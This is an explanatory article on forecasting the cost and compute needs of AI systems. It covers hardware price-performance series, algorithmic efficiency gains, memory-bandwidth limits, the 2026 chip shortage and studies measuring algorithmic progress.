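# Forecasting the cost and compute needs of AI when its software keeps being replaced

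## What hardware-price forecasts assume about software

Time on computer chips makes up much of the cost of building and using an AI system, so forecasts of that cost tend to start from computation. The forecaster estimates how many arithmetic operations a system needs, finds out what an operation costs, and projects that cost forward using the long record of chips doing more computation for the same money. Companies use these projections to plan data centres, and governments use them to judge which AI projects a law written today will still cover in ten years.

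Many of these projections leave out changes in software. The forecaster assumes that the number of operations today's program needs will stay fixed for the whole period, but AI developers keep replacing their methods. A new method may get the same result with a fraction of the operations, or people may adopt it because it can do what the old one could not, possibly with many times more operations. In both cases, the forecast gives the price of running a method that hardly anybody still uses. *Software obsolescence* occurs when people replace an AI method with one they prefer, often one that uses more computation, so that forecasts about the old method stop being useful.

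### Computation and its price

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The size of a finished piece of work is the number of FLOP it took, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s.

*Training compute* is the total computation used to produce a model. *Inference compute* is the computation the finished model uses each time it does a task. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays for inference with every use, as described in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Forecasters of "the cost of AI" have to specify which of the two they mean, because a product with a hundred million users and a laboratory prototype can cost the same to train but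 very different amounts to run.

*Price-performance* is the amount of computation a dollar buys, and there are two ways to measure it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides a chip's speed by its launch price, which gives FLOP/s per dollar and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. The other measure, for chips rented by the hour, is total FLOP per dollar. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and rented for about $3.44 an hour in 2024, according to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay on the falling cost of training small language models. At that speed and price, a dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Real programs reach only a fraction of the peak speed, called the utilisation. The researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines,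 according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts. At one third, the dollar bought about 7 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP.

With these terms the cost of any piece of AI work follows from one identity:

**cost = computation required × price per unit of computation**

The price per unit of compute is one divided by price-performance, so a chip that does twice as much per dollar halves that price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the same relation starting from the money. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b = f_h(i)* operations, where the function *f_h* represents hardware price-performance. Those operations produce a model with performance *p = f_a(b)*, where *f_a* represents the efficiency of the algorithms, so *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Better chips improve *f_h* and better software improves *f_a*. The cost identity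 reverses this chain, going from a chosen performance to the number of operations it takes, and then to what they cost.

A *hardware-only forecast* holds the required computation constant and changes only the price of hardware. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, *f_h* improves every year while *f_a* stays at its value on the day of the forecast. The identity is true by definition, so the risk of error comes from holding *f_a* constant.

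GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows roughly how large the error can be. Training its largest version cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 at the time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the improvement in hardware price per FLOP between 2019 and 2024 at about tenfold. A forecaster in 2019 who knew future chip prices exactly but assumed no change in software would therefore have predicted a 2024 cost of $4,300 to $5,000. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, matched the model's score on a sentence-completion test for $672, so the forecast would have been about six to seven times too high. The essay attributes about a factor of three to fewer operations, which came from better training text and from no longer passing over the same text many times. It attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to programs that kept the chips busier. The split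 is rough, since some inputs could be off by a factor of four, and the gain from busier chips might be close to zero.

Utilisation also shows that hardware and software are less separate than the identity suggests. A program that doubles utilisation halves the price of each useful operation on the same chip, and a forecaster who takes price-performance from specification sheets will miss this saving.

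### Less computation for the same result, more computation for a better one

Software changes the computation required in two ways, and for a forecaster they pull in opposite directions.

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives as one example the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed to match an older result is its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a laboratory reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, the gain is 3. *Effective compute* is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software since a base year, so if the laboratory then uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method, it has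 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. The calculation is this simple only when a method's gain is the same for small and large training runs. A gain that changes with the amount of compute is a *scale-dependent gain*.

Image recognition shows both factors of the identity. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 200 times. They cite studies in which chip price-performance doubled roughly every two years and better methods halved the required computation every nine months. Over four years, those rates give a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from software, or about 160 together, which is close to the observed fall. A 2017 forecast based only on hardware would have predicted only the factor of 4.

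The other change increases compute use. Developers seldom use an efficiency gain to cut compute; they usually build more capable systems that use more than the gain saved. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats the use of more compute in training and inference as the fundamental reason that capabilities advance. Training runs grow, and so does the work per answer, because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and agents read files, run programs and try again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) counted tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write, in three kinds of programming work. On average, an agent carrying out a coding task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single reasoning question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code over several turns. These are different tasks, so the ratios reflect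 both a method that uses more tokens and a bigger job. The combined effect is still what matters when budgeting a programming team's AI use, because programmers who get an agent hand over whole tasks instead of asking for snippets.

A hardware-only forecast overestimates the cost of a fixed result because it omits efficiency gains, and underestimates the cost of the systems people will be running because it omits growth in the computation they use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both effects in one set of prices from April 2024 to November 2025, reported in *The Price of Progress*. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5 to 10 times a year, while the price of running the best model available at the time on the same benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year. The evidence for the rise is thin because the regressions include only five to seven of these models per benchmark.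 In the paper's illustration, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a 1% improvement in performance takes a hundred times more inference, the state of the art costs ten times as much as before.

The two errors in a hardware-only forecast apply to different things, since the cost of a fixed result falls while the cost of a result that keeps changing rises. The errors might cancel in a single number in some years, but no buyer pays the average of the two costs.

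### What to hold fixed

So before estimating anything, the forecaster has to choose what will count as the same thing throughout the forecast. There are four usual choices.

A hardware-only forecast is the right one when the code and the model stay the same and only the machines change. This applies to a hospital that would have to repeat the approval process to replace its diagnostic model, or to a supplier that has promised to keep a named model running.

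A forecast can **hold capability fixed** and assume that people reach it by whatever method is cheapest at the time. This suits the question of when something that only a few companies can do today will be within reach of a small firm, a university or a criminal. As the cost falls, more people can reach a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates that, at a software gain of about 3 times a year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who want to catch every run that reaches a given capability must therefore watch smaller and smaller clusters.

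**The frontier system** is the most capable AI system available at a given date, regardless of its cost or compute needs. Investors in AI laboratories, the utilities that will supply the power, and governments that worry only about the most advanced capabilities all need forecasts for this system. Scher and Thiergart note that such a government may be able to focus only on whoever has the most compute. Pilz and colleagues explain why with what they call the performance effect. The same efficiency gains that let small developers catch up with earlier systems also raise what a given budget can achieve, so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

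**A job done to the standard of the day.** The job stays the same (translating a contract, answering a customer, fixing a fault in a program), but the quality people accept changes with what is available. Operating budgets and multi-year comparisons between AI and wages depend on this choice. It is the hardest of the four to forecast because it requires predicting a standard as well as a cost.

Pilz and colleagues were writing about competition between developers, but two of their observations also help with forecasting costs. The first is that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further gains hardly matter, so the required standard has stopped rising and the job gets cheaper. The second is that success in trading or litigation depends on being better than the opponent. The required standard in such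 fields rises with the best available systems, and the cost of the job may follow the cost of those systems.

Even within one dataset, the measured change in AI prices depends on what is held fixed. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected the list prices for access to language models from January 2025 to July 2026. When he followed each model's own price, which is equivalent to holding the program fixed, he found a fall of about 7% a year. When he held capability fixed, using a scale built from benchmark scores, he found a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from roughly 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. He could not establish a decline in the price per completed task, but that result is weak because he measured token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. All of these figures are based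 on list prices, which reflect sellers' profit margins as well as computation.

### One training run, ten years on

In this example, a training run costs $1 million today, and the growth rates are illustrative round numbers. Each year, hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4, software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3, and the compute used for the frontier system grows by a factor of 4. Over ten years, these compound to 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29, 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 and 4¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 million.

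| Held fixed | Computation required | Price per unit | Cost in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program | unchanged | ÷ 29 | about $35,000 |
| Same capability | ÷ 59,000 | ÷ 29 | about $0.59 |
| Frontier system | × 1.05 million | ÷ 29 | about $36 billion |
| Job to the standard of the day | depends on the standard | ÷ 29 | between $0.59 and $36 billion |

The price column is the same in every row, so the entire difference between $0.59 and $36 billion, a factor of about 60 billion, comes from the column that a hardware-only forecast leaves blank. The answer for the job matches the same-capability answer if the job's standard never changes, and the frontier answer if the standard always equals the frontier.

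The fifty-nine-cent figure is not credible, because it assumes that software efficiency will triple every year for a decade. That 59,000-fold gain from software alone would let $17 of computation at today's prices do what $1 million does now. By comparison, Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that by January 2026 he could train a model of GPT-2's level for about $73, after seven years of improvement in chips and software together. The forecast therefore implies that less than a quarter of that computation will produce a model equal to one that costs $1 million today. Some gains can also be made only once. GPT-2's training passed over the same text repeatedly, and a developer who has stopped doing that cannot get the same gain again. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* does allow that training efficiency at small scale could improve by several more orders of magnitude (factors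 of ten) before it levels off. A very large fall in cost therefore cannot be ruled out, but nothing supports the assumption that it will continue at the same pace every year until 2036.

The $36 billion for one training run is close to what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was already spending per year on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which the estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at close to $40 billion. It also assumes a small starting run of $1 million. If the starting run costs $100 million, the same rates give $3.6 trillion, more than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. With compute growing 4 times a year and its price falling only 1.4 times, spending has to grow nearly threefold every year, and at some point there will not be enough money, chips or electricity. *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's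 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this argument about the growth of the preceding decade and concluded that it almost certainly could not continue.

Cotra's draft report deals with the problem by assuming that every trend eventually flattens. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes her model as the product of three components (the price of compute, the willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress), each following a logistic curve, which rises at a steady percentage rate and then levels off. Spending on one training run stops rising at about 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic progress stops after a total gain of between one and five orders of magnitude. At the example's rate of 3 times a year, the gain would reach 4.8 orders of magnitude in ten years, close to her highest ceiling. Her ceilings are guesses, but so is the assumption, in a constant-rate forecast,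 that progress won't reach a ceiling before the forecast ends.

### Telling which question a forecast answers

Published forecasts seldom say whether they are pricing a program, a capability, the frontier or a job, but a reader can usually tell from what must stay the same through the final year. A forecast that requires the same model or the same number of FLOP is about a program. One that uses a fixed test score or a phrase like "GPT-4-level" is about a capability. One that refers to the "leading", "largest" or "state of the art" system at each date is about the frontier. One that requires the customer to still be willing to accept the work is about a job.

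Karpathy's GPT-2 figures, which he summarised as a fall in cost of about 2.5 times a year, hold a test score fixed. They are therefore evidence about the cost of a given capability and can't be used to predict what a competitive language model will cost to train. The same applies to a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which put the fall in the cost of a given level of performance at 13 times a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also fixes capability, but describes the price per token, which fell more than ten times "at an equivalent performance level" over about two years. A newer model can be cheaper per token but more expensive per answer if its answers use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their own estimates of the fall, which count the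 cost of completing a whole benchmark, were lower than earlier ones.

Some figures are mistaken for cost forecasts but fit none of the four. Anthropic's total spending on compute depends on how many customers it has as well as on what each system needs. A chart of FLOP/s per dollar gives only the price half of the identity, and Our World in Data warns that software brings separate gains. Forecasting AI costs from the chart requires multiplying the price by an amount of computation. If that amount stays fixed at what today's program needs, the result is a forecast for today's program.

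A forecast can also go wrong by calculating the cost of a fixed capability and then drawing a conclusion about the frontier. Suppose someone calculates that today's best model will cost very little to train in 2036 and concludes that universities will then be able to compete with the leading laboratories. This doesn't follow, because the laboratories will have had the same ten years of better chips and software, and will have far more money than universities to spend on them.

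## Estimating the hardware price trend

Every row of the training-run example divides the price of computation by 29, based on the assumption that hardware improves 1.4 times a year. A forecaster can replace that assumption with an estimate by collecting the speeds and prices of chips sold at different dates and fitting a growth rate to their price-performance. Published rates differ widely, mostly because they use different chips, prices, units and years.

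### Building a price-performance series

The most useful current series for AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which covers 24 chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The calculation for each quarter is:

**performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)**

This average is weighted by spending, so it mostly reflects the chips that people buy in quantity. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 accounted for a little over half of the roughly $60 billion spent. The weighted average more than doubled between the third quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025, while a series that followed the best bargain in these data, Google's TPU v6e, would have barely changed. The v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but Google did not sell it to outside buyers in those years, so its price is of little use for anyone else's budget.

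Most AI chips have no official list price. Epoch AI estimates one purchase price for each from reported deals and executives' statements, and for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturers. This makes their chips look less expensive than they would be for an outside customer, who would also pay the designer's profit margin, as Nvidia's customers do. Rental prices, which include running costs, react faster to scarcity and can follow a different trend. *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that in 2015 renting computation in the cloud cost about a hundred times as much as getting it in other ways, and that the rental price then roughly halved by late 2017. It concluded that hardware prices might have only a small influence on cloud prices. A company that plans to rent should therefore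 use rental prices, even though the records are shorter and noisier.

Inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% without adjusting for inflation. Over ten years those rates compound to factors of 54 and 41, so a budget in future dollars should use the lower rate.

Numerical precision matters much more. Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and they do more calculations per second with shorter, less exact numbers. Our World in Data uses 32-bit speeds throughout, which keeps the chips comparable but misses much of what AI developers gain, since they now train mostly with shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so one 8-bit operation counts as two 4-bit ones. This is a convention, and a 4-bit operation is worth half an 8-bit one only to someone whose software still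 works at 4 bits. Future gains from shorter numbers are also limited, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit.

### The long-run rate and the recent one

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters often use a version that tracks computing power per dollar, which AI Impacts calls price-performance Moore's law, for instance to estimate when hardware for a human-level AI will become affordable. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimated that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter of a century.

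Other studies, which covered different periods and types of computing, found different rates. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that computing per dollar had grown by 55% a year since 1940, or tenfold about every five years. Growth was less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% after 1980. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who counted floating-point operations, found tenfold growth every 7.7 years. In 2017, AI Impacts studied graphics chips (GPUs), the type that most AI developers use, and found tenfold growth only about every 10 to 16 years. It saw no sign of a slowdown within its data, which began around 2011.

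Precision probably explains part of that slow period. The 2017 estimate counted 32-bit operations. AI Impacts noticed that 64-bit performance per dollar had not improved in five years, and guessed that chipmakers were sacrificing it for 32-bit speed. Chipmakers later made a similar shift toward 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that specialised 16-bit circuits ran about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a gain that a 32-bit series leaves out.

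Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year has a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years and a ten-year factor of *g*¹⁰. At 49% a year, *g* is 1.49, the doubling time is 1.7 years, and the ten-year factor is 54. Converting the other rates in the same way makes them comparable.

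| Series | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Ten-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar since the 1940s (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 1.35 | 2.3 years | 20 |
| Computing per dollar, 25 years to 2015 (AI Impacts) | 1.78 | 1.2 years | 316 |
| GPUs, about 2011 to 2017 (AI Impacts) | 1.15 to 1.26 | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 4 to 10 |
| AI chips, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 54 |
| The same, to mid-2024 only | 1.06 | 12 years | 1.8 |
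| The same, from mid-2024 only | about 2 | about 1 year | about 1,000 |

The last three rows come from one dataset, yet they put the year-ten cost of the program that costs $1 million to run today at about $19,000, $560,000 or $1,000. Extrapolating from either half alone would be misleading, because the flat half ended and the steep half began when a new generation of chips arrived. Even the full period is short and contains only one complete changeover between generations. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. A line through all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%.

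Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. The GB300 has about 37 times the performance per dollar, which over nine years is again a gain of about 49% a year. This agreement makes the central estimate easier to trust, though two chips are thin evidence and some of the gain came from lower-precision number formats. A forecaster who wants one rate for AI chips can reasonably assume that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. The range around that rate should be wider than 36% to 66%, because that interval reflects only the scatter in three years of data and the trend could change by the 2030s.

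### When memory sets the speed

All these series count arithmetic. Whether arithmetic is what the buyer needs depends on the software.

A language model processes the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again, along with stored results for the text so far. The speed of this transfer is the *memory bandwidth*. A chip's arithmetic circuits are idle while they wait for the data.

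Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Serving *B* users at a time takes about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds of arithmetic and about 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds of data transfer. The rack can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

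With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and the transfer takes 919, so a rack with double the FLOP/s would finish no sooner. At about 870 users the two times are equal, and the same rack produces about six times as many tokens per second as it did with 100, because each reading of the weights serves more people. With more users than that, arithmetic is the limit and extra FLOP/s help. The value of a FLOP/s therefore depends on how many users the operator can serve together, which depends on demand and scheduling software. Training processes long stretches of text in parallel, as prompt reading does, so FLOP per dollar suits training forecasts better than serving forecasts.

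A price series based on FLOPs can miss gains from better memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as the H100, but it has more memory, and its memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026* quotes Nvidia's claim that the H200 runs one language model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's price series treats the two chips as one product with the H100's specifications, so it omits this gain.

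Links between chips can matter even more, since large models are spread across many chips that must exchange results for every token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. According to a summary on the SemiWiki forum, the racks delivered 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar, depending on how quickly each user needed an answer. The high end reflects a setting that suits the new racks especially well, but even the low end is more than five times the gain in Epoch AI's price series, which is less than twofold from an H100 to a GB200.

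Forecasters can't fix this by switching permanently from one trend to another, because the balance between computing speed and memory bandwidth keeps changing. In Epoch AI's older hardware study, chip speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth about 5-fold. By 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI memory bandwidth was growing faster than its total computing speed, by a factor of 4.1 a year compared with 3.4.

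### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's *AI chips* presents the Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li published in November 2026, as a way to compare chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request has 262,000 tokens of context already stored in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. An agent well into a long task makes requests like this. The stored context fills memory, and the chip must keep reading it, so memory size, memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip links all affect the score.

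Li applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, their combined capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A planner who used 8-bit speed to project how many agents the world could run would have underestimated the number by a factor of about 1.8 after one year. Blackwell chips explain most of the gap, because they provide about 73% of the agentic capacity but only 50% of the peak speed.

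These figures measure total capacity, which also grows when people buy more chips, so neither is a price trend. Capacity growth is easy to confuse with a price trend because Epoch AI publishes the two side by side. *Trends in AI* (2026) gives growth of 1.49 times a year for performance per dollar and 2.5 times a year for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Over ten years, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 54 and the computing power sold by a factor of about 9,500, with higher spending accounting for the difference.

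A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index. Epoch AI's speed and price data imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100. If an H200 costs about the same as an H100, a rough estimate is that a dollar spent on GB300s buys about five times as much agentic inference as a dollar spent on H200s, and 2.3 times as many bit-operations.

The index estimates what hardware could do without accounting for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a newer model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, with the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, bringing a 2.2-fold gain per chip. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, instead measures performance by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents and counting how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable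 speed. Nvidia claims that the GB300 can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. That is a vendor's best case, and because it is measured per unit of power, it is more useful for planning around limited electricity than around a limited budget.

### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025 and gives most chips one price for their whole sales life, so it can't show that the same hardware later became more expensive.

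The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* tracks the price of one workstation chip, the RTX PRO 6000. The chip cost about $8,565 at launch in March 2025, $13,250 earlier in 2026, and then $16,000, which is 87% more than at launch. Demand and a shortage of memory chips both pushed up the price, and the research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. Large cloud companies with long-term contracts probably faced smaller increases.

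Rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter and started to recover in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By October, rents were up since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the data firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports figures from another firm, Silicon Data, that show a smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. Either B200 rents nearly doubled between August and October or the two firms track different contracts. Rents clearly rose, however, and Ewan Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud provider Nebius raised its rates for four Nvidia chips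 by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

A long forecast depends on whether the shortage has raised prices once or changed the rate of improvement. If prices rise by 87% and the old trend of 49% improvement a year then resumes from there, the buyer loses about 1.6 years of progress, and the ten-year gain falls from 54-fold to 29-fold. If the shortage instead cut the rate of improvement to 22% a year, the ten-year gain would be about 7-fold.

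The evidence so far fits a temporary interruption of the price trend better than a lasting break. Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January, and since its design has not changed, the increase must come from scarcity. Meanwhile, chips have kept improving. Epoch AI reports that the number of Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. The flat stretch before mid-2024 also looked like stagnation until Blackwell arrived, although it was caused by a gap between chip generations rather than a shortage.

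The shortage could still last longer than the period many budgets cover. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly 10 times a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4 times, though it warned that the demand figure was very uncertain. It also estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4 times a year. A forecast for 2027 should therefore start from current price quotes. A forecast for 2036 can reasonably keep the long-run rate but delay it by one to three years.

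### Signs of a bad hardware estimate

A sudden jump in the trend when a new generation arrives often means that someone has compared speeds measured at different precisions, so a speed without a stated precision is unusable. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* specifies that the B200's advertised 9,000 trillion is with 4-bit numbers. Dividing 9,000 by 989 gives a ninefold improvement, but multiplying each speed by its number of bits first reduces it to 2.3-fold.

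Mixing different kinds of prices can create a false trend. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A series that started with advertised prices and ended with transaction prices would show a 22% fall even if nothing had become cheaper. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a third kind of price, an "implied" $9.52 an hour for the B200 in late November. Comparing that with Silicon Data's August figure would also mix two measures.

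Using peak speeds causes fewer problems if utilisation stays constant, because peak and achieved speeds then grow at the same rate. AI Impacts made this assumption in 2017, but it fails when software shifts from work limited by arithmetic to work limited by memory. When Epoch AI fitted its inference model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The estimate for one rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

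Measured speeds need checking too. AI Impacts found fivefold disparities between versions of Geekbench, a popular benchmark. It also warned that because its researchers looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, the mistakes that remained were probably ones that gave believable results.

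## Measuring how fast software cuts the compute a capability needs

The training-run example also assumed that software cuts the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 3 every year. The forecast is far more sensitive to this factor than to the hardware rate. Over ten years, an annual factor of 1.6 compounds to 110, 3 to 59,000, and 10 to ten billion. Researchers have published estimates near all three annual factors.

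Researchers infer gains in software efficiency by comparing the training compute of models that reached the same result at different dates, so they need a release date, a test score and a compute figure for each model. Developers often keep the compute figure secret, and most tests soon become too easy to tell models apart. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, also points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that a "level of performance" depends on the benchmark and the metric. For example, language models have steadily improved at predicting text, but the length of text they can handle has followed a different trend.

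Some studies report how many months it takes for the required compute to halve, and others report the factor by which it falls each year. A halving time of 16 months equals a factor of 1.7 a year, and a halving time of 8 months equals a factor of 2.8.

### Retraining later models to an old score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train newer models until they match an old one and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet photographs. They trained open-source versions of later classifiers from scratch and noted when each reached that score. They calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training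 set and the number of passes through the set.

EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it used 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. The required compute had therefore halved about every 16 months. GoogleNet, which came before EfficientNet-b0, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. It used 11 times fewer passes, but 2.6 times as many operations per pass.

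Even a direct measurement depends on choices about training. Hernandez and Brown at first used a standard schedule that sharply cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) after 30 passes, and many models then jumped to AlexNet's level on the 31st. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing the final accuracy. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, though, that lowers the yearly factor only from 1.7 to 1.6.

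The result's main weakness is that it applies to one modest target in one field. Hernandez and Brown found that in translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a factor of nearly 4 a year. Outsiders also can't afford to repeat the measurement with the largest current language models.

The AlexNet figure, a halving time of 16 months, which Cotra used in her 2020 forecast, is now mostly of historical interest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred vision systems and found a halving time of nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. A forum post about the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The 16-month estimate is well inside that interval, so the newer study is better evidence that the rate is uncertain than that it is faster than previously estimated.

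### Fitting one equation to many language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used the same statistical approach for text. They collected published scores from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023. The score was the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a standard collection of text. They started from a known relation between loss and the size of a training run, and added two terms for software:

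**L = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)ᵅ + B ÷ (D × q_D)ᵝ**

- *L* is the loss, and *E* is the part of it that no model could remove. The main version of the fit sets *E* to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.
- *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens of training text.
- *A* and *B* set the size of the errors that come from having too few weights or too little text. They differ between test collections.
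- *α* and *β* determine how quickly those errors shrink as *N* and *D* grow.
- *q_N* and *q_D* represent software. Both equal 1 in the base year and then grow at a constant percentage rate. If *q_D* is 2, a model gets as much out of each token as a base-year model got out of two.

Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the total saving in compute is *q_N* × *q_D*. For instance, if *q_N* doubled every 24 months and *q_D* every 12, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

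The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3, and many later forecasts take their "3 times a year" from it. The researchers also estimated that switching to the Transformer improved performance as much as using about 7 times more compute, with an interval from 3 to 46.

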